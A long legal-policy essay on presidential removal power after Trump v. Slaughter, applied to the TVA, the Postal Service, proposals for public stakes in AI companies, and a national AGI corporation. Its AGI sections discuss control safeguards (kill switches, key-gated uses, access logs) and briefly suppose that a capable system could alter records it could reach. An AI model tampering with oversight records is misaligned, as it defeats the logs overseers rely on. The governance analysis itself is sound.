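The argument that a corporation's ordinary business is not executive power starts with Roberts's phrase "against private parties". All the FTC powers he described involve making people do things. A city that buys electricity from the TVA, by contrast, signs a contract, and a private utility could supply the same electricity. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Hamilton defended the First Bank on similar grounds, saying its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". The First Congress, whose views on removal Roberts treated as nearly decisive, chartered that bank for public purposes and gave the president no power over its directors.

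The opposing argument is that Roberts gave one sure sign of executive power, not a full definition. Government departments also do much work that compels nobody. The Army builds dams and the Navy buys ships, and it would be strange if Congress could protect the secretary of the Navy from dismissal because buying ships compels nobody. The TVA's directors likewise decide how to carry out an act of Congress with public property. Roberts quoted the Court's statement in *Bowsher* that interpreting a law to implement it is "the very essence" of executing it. The case he relied on most, *Myers*, was about a postmaster, and even Slaughter conceded that a president must be able to dismiss such an official at will.

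Most government corporations also do more than sell things. The TVA can condemn land and forbid people to build docks on the Tennessee River without its approval. The Postal Service can also condemn land, employs armed inspectors who investigate mail crimes, and writes rules, such as the one on mail ballots in 2026. A judge could find executive power in any of these activities without deciding how to classify commercial ones such as selling stamps.

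The case for at-will removal is stronger when the government owns the corporation and the president appoints its whole board. Roberts's main concern was that someone voters can dismiss should answer for the use of public power, and a public monopoly with no shareholders raises that concern as much as the FTC does. The argument from the early banks works much better where private owners choose most of the directors.

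### What the Amtrak cases add

Congress cannot avoid the question by calling a corporation private. Under *Lebron*, the 1995 case about a billboard Amtrak rejected, that label settles only matters Congress controls, such as whether ordinary agency laws apply.

*Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) applied the same idea to the separation of powers. A 2008 law required Amtrak and a federal agency to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains, most of which run on track that freight railroads own. The freight railroads argued that Congress could not let a private company help regulate them. The Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, because the government held more than 90 percent of its stock, the president appointed most of its board, and Congress set many of its goals and paid it large subsidies. The railroads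 won a year later on another ground, when an appeals court held that Amtrak was too self-interested to regulate them fairly.

These cases do not settle the status of corporate directors, because being part of the government is not quite the same as exercising executive power. But if the president appoints a corporation's whole board, Congress could not protect the directors from removal by declaring the corporation private and claiming that they are not government officers.

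### Three boards under the new law

| | TVA | Postal Service | Comsat-type company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors the president appoints | All nine | Nine of eleven | Three of fifteen |
| Limit on removal by the president | None | "Only for cause" | None stated |
| Powers over outsiders | Condemning land, approving structures on the river | Condemning land, investigating crimes, writing mail rules | Almost none |
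| Can the president dismiss a majority? | Yes | Probably | No |

*Slaughter* changes little for the TVA's directors, whom presidents could already dismiss at will after the *Morgan* ruling. Its main effect is that Congress probably can no longer give them for-cause protection. Their five-year terms do not protect them from dismissal, because, as the Supreme Court explained in *Cook*, a term without some protection from removal is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

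The position of the TVA's chief executive is less certain. The board appoints him, and in July 2025 the White House had to go through the board to seek Don Moul's resignation. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* raises the question of whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under the heads of agencies. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". But the Court did not overrule the older rule that whoever appoints an officer can also remove him, unless a statute provides otherwise. For now the board has the better claim, though a president could test the point by dismissing the chief executive directly. The same problem could arise with the postmaster general, whom only the governors can dismiss.

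The postal governors will probably lose their for-cause protection if a president challenges it. The Federal Reserve's governors kept theirs on historical grounds, but the Postal Service's history as a cabinet department counts against its governors. Their best argument is that they mainly run a delivery business, while a separate commission regulates their prices. A judge who took "against private parties" literally might accept that argument, at least in a dispute over delivery trucks, but it would be much weaker in a dispute over the ballot rule.

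If a court struck down the removal clause, it would probably leave the rest of the Postal Service's charter in force, as the Supreme Court has usually done when it found removal rules invalid. The governors would still have fixed terms and a party limit, but a president could remove them at will.

If the clause survived, *Cook* would make it protect the postal governors more than it did when George H. W. Bush threatened them over their lawsuit. The governors have fixed terms and for-cause protection, which together gave Cook a right to notice and a hearing. The government also conceded in her case that "for cause" rules out dismissal over a policy disagreement. But Roberts tied the high standard for cause to the Federal Reserve's unique role, so judges might accept weaker reasons for dismissing a postal governor.

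A company like Comsat is the best protected of the three against dismissals. The president cannot fire directors he did not appoint, and his own appointees are too few to make the company part of the government. He appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors, the same proportion as the Second Bank's five of 25. That protection would become doubtful if the government took control of the board. If Congress gave such a company power to regulate others, the regulated companies could raise the freight railroads' original objection, this time against a company that really was private.

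The president may also gain control of the outside bodies that check these corporations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Postal Regulatory Commission both regulate others, so their members are more like FTC commissioners than corporate directors are. Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. The NRC can still withhold a license, as it did from Watts Bar 1, but a president who wants a license issued quickly could now try to dismiss the commissioners as well as the TVA's directors. This may matter more than *Slaughter*'s effect on corporate boards, because the NRC was one of the few bodies that could stop the TVA.

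### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that do not depend on removal protection. It had regulatory commissions in mind, but most of the tools would also work in a corporate charter.

Senate confirmation lets senators block a nominee who would simply take orders. Congress could extend it to officers whom a board now appoints, such as a chief executive. But the president would then nominate the chief executive, and the board would lose its most useful power. Confirmation also gives no protection once an officer is confirmed, and slow confirmations once left the Postal Service with no governors.

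A quorum rule lets the Senate stall a board, but it can also deter dismissals, since a president who fires too many directors cannot get anything approved. It does not deter a president who wants the corporation to do nothing, because he can break the quorum himself. It also failed to deter the president at the TVA in 2025, who broke the quorum even though his party wanted faster construction.

Congress could require a supermajority for major decisions. On a party-balanced board this would normally give the minority party a veto, but a president could fire the minority members and leave a smaller board that agreed with him. To stop the smaller board from meeting the threshold, Congress could base it on the total number of seats, including vacant ones. If the board had nine seats and one party could hold at most five, a six-vote requirement would always need at least one vote from outside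 the president's party. A president could still refuse to appoint anyone from outside his party, and the board would then be unable to make any decision the rule covered.

Procedural rules are harder for a president to get around because judges can enforce them no matter who sits on the board, as they did against the Postal Service in 2020. The rules also slow decisions, which is a particular problem for a corporation because Congress often chooses that form for its speed. A charter could apply them only to a few decisions that would be difficult to reverse, such as starting a reactor or selling a major technology.

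The last option is to give the corporation less power or to divide its powers among several bodies. A president cannot use a dismissal to obtain a power that Congress never granted. But a corporation with less power can do less of what the public may want, and dividing the work may leave nobody able to finish it.

Congress would need to write limits on a self-financing corporation into its original charter, because adding them later could be harder. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, warned that Congress can grant a power by a simple majority but may need two thirds of both houses to take it back over a president's veto. He pointed to control of appropriations as Congress's most important remaining tool, but Congress has little such control over a corporation that finances itself.

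## Proposals for public ownership of frontier AI

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the public half of every large American AI company. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Its independence would rest on the same kind of limit on removing members that the Supreme Court struck down eleven days later in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump also wants federal stakes in the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current models, but he has talked about far smaller stakes. Other proposals would put governments in charge of the laboratories themselves.

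### A tax paid in shares

The idea behind Sanders's bill came from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed that large AI firms pay a new tax in stock instead of cash. They wanted the public to get only limited governance rights, according to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), but Sanders wants much broader rights. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI business within 90 days.

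The companies would pay with new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Whenever the firm issued more shares, including to its staff, it would owe the government an equal number.

This second rule would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sold $10 billion of new shares. The new investors would own about 9 percent of the company, and all of it would come out of the private shareholders' half. Normally every shareholder, including the government, would give up a little. AI laboratories keep raising money to train larger models, so their private shareholders' stake would shrink further each time.

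In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Congress could appropriate 5 percent of the fund's value each year, less administrative costs. At $7 trillion, that would be about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies typically pay no dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to get cash, and its stake would shrink. The government could instead use its votes to press the companies for dividends, which would leave them less to spend on research.

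### The commission

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, but only from lists from congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three. For five of the seats, they would have to consult the senior minority member of a committee.

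No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. This limit would not guarantee the opposition any seats, because the leaders could fill their lists with independents who agreed with them. Sanders, for example, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

If courts accepted the lists, they would restrict a president more than anything in the charters of the TVA or the Postal Service. Courts might reject them because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate, and the bill sets no minimum number of names, so a leader could send a list of one.

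The commission would pay its own costs from the fund, without an annual appropriation. It would have to publish its votes every quarter, but the bill gives no outside body the power to reject its decisions.

### The removal clause after *Slaughter*

Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner "only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same restriction protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until *Slaughter*.

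A court would probably let the president dismiss commissioners at will. The commission's best defense would be that it exercises no executive power because it only votes shares, as any investor does. But the government would have obtained the shares by force of law, and the bill orders the commission to use them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, a mandate no ordinary shareholder has. The commission also looks too little like the early banks to qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception.

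The bill has no clause on whether the rest of the law would survive if a court struck down part of it, and it makes no other arrangement for voting the shares. If a court struck down only the removal clause, as is likely, the president could dismiss every commissioner while the commission held half the votes in every large AI company, which is close to the opposite of the bill's purpose. Sanders could have guarded against this fairly simply, for example by requiring the fund's shares to be voted in the same proportions as everyone else's if the removal clause were struck down.

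The president would still need the leaders' lists and the Senate to replace commissioners he dismissed. But he could leave the seats empty, and the bill sets no quorum. The bill also doesn't stagger the five-year terms or let commissioners stay until their successors arrive, so every seat could become vacant at about the same time even without dismissals. Nobody would then have a clear right to vote the shares. Many companies need a majority of their shares represented to hold a valid shareholders' meeting, and the private owners, with exactly half, could not meet that requirement alone. A president might argue that the treasury secretary, who would hold the shares after companies paid the tax, could also vote them.

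*Slaughter* also affects the order to split up companies like Google, because the bill makes the FTC responsible for enforcing it.

### Directors with public duties

The commission would have to put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders. It could often win board elections too, since some private shareholders never vote.

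Unlike the president's appointees at Comsat and Fannie Mae, the fund's representatives would have to advance the commission's public goals even when this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This would make them much more useful to the public, but a president would also have much more to gain from controlling the commission.

Each company's chief executive would still run its AI systems, and its board could still dismiss him. A president who wanted a company to release a model early would have to pressure the commissioners, who would have to persuade the fund's directors, who would then have to persuade or replace the chief executive. Any of these people could refuse. At the TVA in 2020, though, managers gave up their outsourcing plan three days after Trump dismissed two directors.

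Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but his bill would make this difficult. It would bar the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. Using those votes to make OpenAI and Anthropic both delay their next models would arguably break this rule. The commission could slow one company at a time, but that would mostly help the others.

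American Action Forum has the opposite concern, arguing that representatives with identical goals will vote alike on every board and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the ban on coordination. It compares the arrangement to the interlocking boards that Congress banned in the Clayton Antitrust Act. Both criticisms may be right, because the ban would stop an open agreement to pause but might well not stop directors from quietly steering rival companies the same way.

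Parts of the bill also look hastily drafted. It bars commissioners from serving on AI companies' boards but also requires reports on what "each commissioner serving on the board" has done there.

The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Columbia Gorge News reported that the bill had no listed cosponsors the day after its introduction.

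### Trump's smaller stakes

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Trump called the idea a "partnership with the American public". The stakes under discussion were 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The companies would give up the shares voluntarily.

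By July, OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 percent stake and wanted other laboratories to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks as very preliminary.

A stake of this size would not let the government choose a company's board or dismiss its chief executive. The main risk is a conflict of interest. The government may have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and as a shareholder it would lose money by blocking the release.

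OpenAI's willingness to give away shares is itself a reason for suspicion. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) that the AI companies expect to get back more in favorable policies than they give up in stock. Schneier and Sanders would rather the government tax AI companies' energy use and build its own AI models.

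David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against federal stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute treats the two plans as nearly the same, arguing that a government that shares in companies' profits "inevitably" comes to help direct them. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the government agreed to vote its Intel shares with Intel's board. But the institute is right that the government would also be these companies' regulator and customer, and a president with those powers may not need many shareholder votes to get his way. American Action Forum adds that businesses might choose AI products because of their makers' connections to the White House.

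Avi-Yonah favors a "golden share" like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel. He thinks control is the best reason to take a stake because AI is a matter of national security. A golden share would at least avoid tying the government's income to the companies' growth. He does not specify who would use it, and after *Slaughter* almost any federal official who held it would probably answer to the president. He also concedes that voters might blame the government for harm caused by a partly public company.

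### Laboratories run by governments

Schneier and Sanders returned to public AI in August 2026 with *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, which proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project of democratic countries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would leave AGI to private companies, regulated by the host government, but open their shares to investors around the world.

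| Proposal | Who would command the AI system | Who could dismiss that person |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Each company's chief executive | The company's board, with directors whom the commission chose |
| Trump's minority stakes | Each company's chief executive | The company's board |
| National laboratories | Not specified | Not specified |
| International project | A board of governors, working through contractors | Each country for its own governor; each contractor's board for its chief executive |
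| Open global investment | Each company's chief executive | A board that shareholders elect |

Schneier and Sanders would separate the two companies' model development from their data centers. The model development arms would resemble national laboratories, and the data centers would become something like local water or power utilities. Congress would supervise the research, but they do not specify who would head either part or the rules for removing that person.

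The essay calls the new bodies both national laboratories and government agencies, but a president may have less power to remove a laboratory's director than an agency's head. A president can normally dismiss the head of an agency at will. Contractors operate most of the Energy Department's laboratories and employ their directors, so a president would have to work through the department and the contractor to remove a director.

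Pay would be another difficulty. Schneier and Sanders want civil service salaries and accept that some researchers would leave. They reason that after a crash, few private laboratories might be able to pay more. That is possible, but the TVA's chief executive gave notice soon after Trump proposed to cap his pay, and top AI researchers would face a larger cut. Senator Sanders's bill would not help with a rescue after a crash, since it bars the fund from saving an insolvent AI company.

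Forethought models its proposed project on Intelsat, the satellite organization. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier model training outside the project and hire companies such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind to do the work.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. If choosing the project's director counted as an ordinary decision, an American president could appoint or dismiss the director through his representative on the board. Decisions about a model's basic goals, release or use would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The other eight founders would have 15 percent of the votes between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 percent, just over the two thirds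 needed. If one founder objected, the others would usually need support from later members.

Forethought proposes safeguards in addition to votes. The project would put half of its data centers outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the finished models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking a model would require two thirds of the founders.

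These checks would not depend on American courts or on powers of dismissal. They would be weaker in a confrontation, because the American government could send soldiers to the data centers in the United States and try to disconnect the switches. It would still need the other founders' help to unlock an encrypted model, though perhaps not to use one already running there.

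## Trade-offs in chartering a national AGI project as a government corporation

A purely national AGI project would have only American institutions to restrain an American president, whereas the international project that Forethought describes would rely partly on foreign governments. If Congress chartered the national project as a corporation, it would have to settle the same five matters as for the TVA, from the removal of directors to ownership. AGI makes these choices harder because it could do the work of many of the people who might otherwise refuse an improper order.

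### A board the president can dismiss

After *Slaughter*, Congress should assume that a president can dismiss any director he appoints. An AGI corporation would probably work with the military and intelligence agencies, so its directors would have an even weaker claim to protection from removal than those of the TVA, which mostly sells electricity.

Congress could leave out the board and put one administrator in charge, as it eventually did at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Voters would then know whom to blame, whereas a board that a president controls might only make his decisions look like the independent judgment of experts.

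A board adds witnesses and delay. If nine directors have to vote on an order, at least nine people know about it, and any of them can resign and report it to a congressional committee. A president who dismisses them has to wait for the Senate to confirm their successors, as with the TVA's board.

These obstacles matter only if the order must go through the board. Inside Climate News' *Trump Fires Clean Energy Leader From TVA Board* reports that Michelle Moore, whom Trump dismissed in 2025, had voted against a TVA budget because it delegated decisions on capital projects away from the board. An AGI charter should list decisions the board cannot delegate, such as starting a large training run or giving another agency access to the system.

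*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of civilian experts on AI risk. The technical teams would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a large model, and again before using it inside the project. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board would judge technical safety and, as far as possible, leave strategic uses to others, so a system that passed every safety test could still be used against the president's opponents without a board vote.

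### Revenue and computing bills

An AGI corporation would be much bigger than the TVA. Anthropic, a leading AI company, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The TVA takes in a little over $14 billion a year, according to Everett's *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (2026).

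Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, not counting an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though this overstates the burden because Anthropic's revenue has been growing very quickly. Still, the TVA's $30 billion debt ceiling would cover only about 3 percent of that amount.

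The argument for self-financing is that suppliers of chips and electricity want multiyear contracts, which a project can't easily promise when its funding depends on annual votes in Congress. But if the project succeeded, it could become the most profitable enterprise any government had ever owned, and Congress would lose control of its funding just when the system became dangerous. A corporation that depended on sales would also have a reason to release models early.

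Funding the project through appropriations would let Congress refuse it money, though much of the budget would be secret and few members would be able to study it. As a compromise, Congress could approve money for one large training run at a time, and the corporation would send any profits to the Treasury. Suppliers would charge more because of the uncertainty, and the project would lose time between votes. But Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and members of Congress would examine a bill of that size more closely than they usually examine the budgets of government corporations.

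### Pay and the freedom to refuse

Congress would probably have to exempt the researchers from federal pay limits, because private laboratories would compete for the same people. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, are more hopeful that government can attract an affordable, "mission-driven" staff. They point out that relying on contractors has led to high fees and failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website, and that the government needs its own experts to judge what it buys. Their argument is convincing for testing and evaluation, but less so for the few people who know how to train a frontier model.

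Congress could let the corporation pay market salaries and still keep the civil service rules that make it harder to dismiss somebody who refuses an improper order. Those rules also protect people who are bad at their jobs, which could harm a fast-moving project. The Congressional Research Service adds that *Slaughter* may have implications for civil service protection, so it may not be secure either.

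Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior technical employee halt a training run, but extending the pause would require more senior approval. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power. Disputes over safety would go to a panel, as they do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. These measures are a good way to catch a developing accident, but they would do less to stop deliberate abuse known to only a few people.

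### Checking secret work

Secrecy is not a good reason to exclude outside inspectors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of up to five experts, has a legal right of access to American nuclear weapons facilities. The Energy Department must answer its recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Congress could create a similar body for AGI and give it the power to refuse a license.

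Inspecting the project would be difficult for two reasons. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them work for AI companies, and many of them might join the project. The president could also interfere. After *Slaughter*, he could dismiss the licensing body's members, and since the executive branch grants security clearances, he could try to keep out an inspector he disliked.

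Other bodies are better placed to find out what happened than to stop it. GAO, whose head the president can't dismiss, could audit the project. The congressional intelligence committees can hear classified evidence, but they would need a law or control of the funding to halt anything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, though a president can dismiss most inspectors general. A court can stop an unlawful use only if somebody with a right to sue learns about it.

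### What private shareholders would want

Private owners would share in potentially enormous profits and very likely have an implied federal guarantee. They would also want votes, dividends and some protection against losses when the government delayed a release. A pause for safety would cost them money, and the directors they elected would have a duty to object.

A private majority on the board would be the surest protection against dismissal by a president. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a federally chartered AGI consortium with such a majority. Companies would match federal money, and Congress would have to renew the charter every five years. The model is Sematech, a semiconductor consortium with a $200 million annual budget. Its 14 member companies together paid half, and the Defense Department paid the other half. In 1994 Sematech's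 board voted to give up federal funding after fiscal 1996.

The proposed consortium would arrange electricity and shared computing and fund safety research, but it could not develop its own AGI products. It therefore avoids the hardest question, which is who would command the finished system.

Mixed ownership has other drawbacks. A government that owns shares may protect established companies from new rivals, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. R&D World quotes a critic who thinks foreigners would distrust a partly state-owned American AI company much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. Full public ownership would make this distrust worse, but no board member would have a financial reason to hurry.

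### How AGI differs from electricity and mail

If a president wanted the TVA to punish a city, he would need engineers willing to cut off its power. Presidents have often needed this kind of cooperation, and officials have sometimes refused it. In 1972 the White House asked the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, to investigate a list of people connected with the Democratic presidential campaign. Walters did not act on the list, and the treasury secretary supported him. An AGI system could examine those tax returns itself, so a president would need the cooperation of only the few people who controlled access to it.

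Small groups already control some AI capabilities. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic limited access to its staff, a small set of customers, and partners doing defensive work. The limits were sensible, but they let a few people decide who could use a powerful hacking tool. In a government corporation, those people would work for the president's appointees. Developers might train the system to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controlled its training could remove that refusal.

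AGI would also have direct military uses, which would give a president good reason to demand both secrecy and obedience. Satellites had military uses too, but Comsat's satellites couldn't plan an operation or break into a network, as AGI might.

Short periods also matter more for an AGI project. Staggered terms are meant to slow a president's capture of a board, so that the president can do only limited damage before the next election. Forethought thinks that being able to pause AGI development for even a few months could be "hugely valuable". If so, a few months under the wrong person could do lasting harm, and a nine-year term would do little to prevent it.

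### A president and nine directors

Suppose Congress creates an AGI corporation with nine directors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Five directors make a quorum, a majority of those voting decides, and the board hires the chief executive. The corporation's AGI system already works. Shortly before an election, the president asks the chief executive to use it to break into the opposition party's email, and she refuses.

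If three directors support the president, he can take control of the board by dismissing four of the other six. The remaining five favor him three to two and still make a quorum, so the board can replace the chief executive that day. With five-year terms like the TVA's, a president would expect to fill three or four seats in his first two years.

If only two of the nine directors support the president, dismissing the other seven won't give him a lawful majority, and the remaining two can't replace the chief executive. He can then nominate new directors, try to dismiss her himself, or send officials to take over the building.

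In 2025, the U.S. Institute of Peace, which Congress had created as an "independent nonprofit corporation", went through something close to a forced takeover. The table applies the timing of this and other cases to the example.

| Time after the dismissals | Event | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Officials take over the headquarters | Institute of Peace |
| Day 5 | Officials get into the computers, and a judge refuses an emergency order | Institute of Peace |
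| 2 months | The judge rules for the dismissed directors | Institute of Peace |
| 3½ months | An appeals court suspends her ruling | Institute of Peace |
| 8½ months | The Senate confirms new directors | TVA, April to December 2025 |
| 15 months | The Supreme Court gives a final ruling | *Slaughter* |

The White House told directors of the United States Institute of Peace on March 14 that they were dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. On March 17 police got past the locks on the institute's building and handed it over to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Two days later the team gained access to the computers with help from the institute's technical staff and a former employee who drove to Washington from Georgia, according to ASIS International (2025).

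Judge Beryl Howell found DOGE's takeover of the US Institute of Peace "deeply troubling" but refused to stop it, according to JURIST's *Federal court declines to block DOGE takeover of US Institute of Peace* (2025). By the time she ruled for the institute's directors in May, the staff had lost their jobs and the building was closed, as Michigan Public's *Federal judge blocks Trump's takeover of U.S. Institute of Peace* (2025) reports. The appeals court then let the directors' removals stand while the government appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* (2025).

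The seven directors in the example would have a weaker case than the institute's, because their charter doesn't protect them from dismissal. The chief executive would have a stronger case, since only the board can lawfully replace her, but she might not get her job back while it went on. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office before deciding her case (Good Morning America, 2025).

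New directors could take office sooner than they did at the TVA. In August 2026 the Senate approved more than 70 nominees in a single vote, according to Wiessner's *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026). The president needs only three confirmed to restore the quorum, which might take two or three months with a supportive Senate.

None of this would help the opposition party if officials could use the system on the fifth day. An AGI corporation would guard its computers much better than the institute did, so officials might need longer. But they would need help from only a few people with access, and they could finish the break-in before the first serious court hearing.

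### Four safeguards

The most useful addition would be a rule that certain uses need a second body's consent. These might include surveillance of Americans, police work, hacking of domestic computers and changes to the system's basic goals. Congress could not give itself this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overrule executive decisions without passing a law. Federal judges are a better choice because they serve for life, and a special court already approves secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Congress would have to define the permitted uses so that judges were applying a law and not making policy.

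In the example, the president could then dismiss the whole board and still lack permission. The rule would work best if the system also required a digital key from each body before performing a listed task. Otherwise, compliance would depend on whoever operates the system. The rule would cause delays, and no list would cover every abuse.

An outside licensor would change less. It could stop the corporation from training or deploying an unsafe model, but the system in the example is already licensed. Congress could make the license lapse whenever the board lost its quorum. That would give the president a strong reason not to dismiss seven directors, but it would also let a few hostile senators shut down the system by refusing to confirm new ones. The president could also still use the three-to-two route, which keeps the quorum.

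Logging access would not stop the break-in either, but it would make the break-in harder to hide. The corporation would record who used the system and for what, and immediately send copies to GAO or another body that the president didn't control. Employees who were asked to help would know that investigators could identify them, so some might refuse. However, the president could promise them pardons for federal crimes, and a capable system might be able to alter any record it could reach.

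A sunset date would end the corporation's authority and funding after a set period, such as two years, unless Congress renewed them. It would do nothing in the first week, but if the break-in became public, either house could end the project by declining to renew it, and the president could not veto that. The main risk is that the deadline might fall during a crisis. The charter would also have to require somebody to lock or delete the model, which would still exist after the law expired.

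### The argument for presidential control

If AGI becomes the most powerful thing the government owns, keeping it from the president gives that power to directors and a chief executive whom nobody elected. They may have political aims of their own, and an expert in machine learning has no special right to decide how the country defends itself. Nine obscure directors would also be much harder to hold responsible than a president, whom voters can remove and Congress can impeach in public.

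The Constitutional Convention of 1787 debated a similar question. Some delegates wanted an executive council because they feared that a single president would be "the foetus of monarchy", according to Chief Justice Roberts's account, quoted in *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* (Lucas and O'Neil, 2026). The council's supporters lost, partly because others thought one person could act with more energy.

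Speed could matter even more with AGI. A president can order the use of nuclear weapons without a board vote, and an attack by another country's AI might leave less time to respond than a missile attack would. Rival governments that wanted to negotiate a joint pause would need to deal with somebody who could commit the United States to it. A dispute in the Senate could also leave a board without the quorum it needs to make decisions.

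This is a persuasive case for letting the president direct the system's use against foreign attacks and order a halt on his own, a power Hastings-Woodhouse would also give him. It is much weaker for uses against Americans, because it assumes that voters can punish abuse. A president with access to his opponents' private messages could make that less likely, and a president in his second term doesn't face another election anyway. A charter could let him stop the system by himself but require a second body's consent for domestic uses. That body would also have to decide which uses counted as domestic, because the president might describe his opponents as foreign agents.

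### A department, a laboratory or private companies

Putting the project in a department would be quickest. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, already draws on 17 national laboratories and federal supercomputers for scientific research. The usual federal rules on money and staff would apply, but a president could dismiss the secretary and usually put an acting one in charge immediately. In the example, the president would have to remove one person instead of seven.

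A contractor-run laboratory can pay more than the government does, and its director works for the contractor. The contractor could refuse a president's order, though it might lose its contract. It is probably a better barrier to such orders than a board the president can dismiss. The risk, which Sitaraman and Pascal describe, is that the government would lose the ability to judge the contractor's work.

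Leaving AGI to several regulated companies would divide control further. A president might find one company willing to help him, but its rivals would have their own systems, which potential victims could use to defend themselves. Employees who objected could also move to a competitor. However, the companies would race each other. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead, whereas a single project could set one threshold for stopping.

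Regulation would also depend on people the president can dismiss. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, a June 2026 House proposal, would write rules for frontier AI into law, but executive branch officials would have to enforce them. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, warns that independent agencies may no longer be a dependable check on companies in which the government owns shares.

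The companies might not stay independent in an emergency, either. The Defense Production Act lets the government make businesses accept some defense contracts. One threat to use such a power against Anthropic was called "a sort of soft nationalization" in a description quoted by Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that, read literally, the act could let a president take enough computing power to stop private frontier training, though it is disputed whether he could do this without Congress or the courts. The president would at least have to issue orders to several companies with the money and lawyers to fight them, which would be difficult to do in secret.
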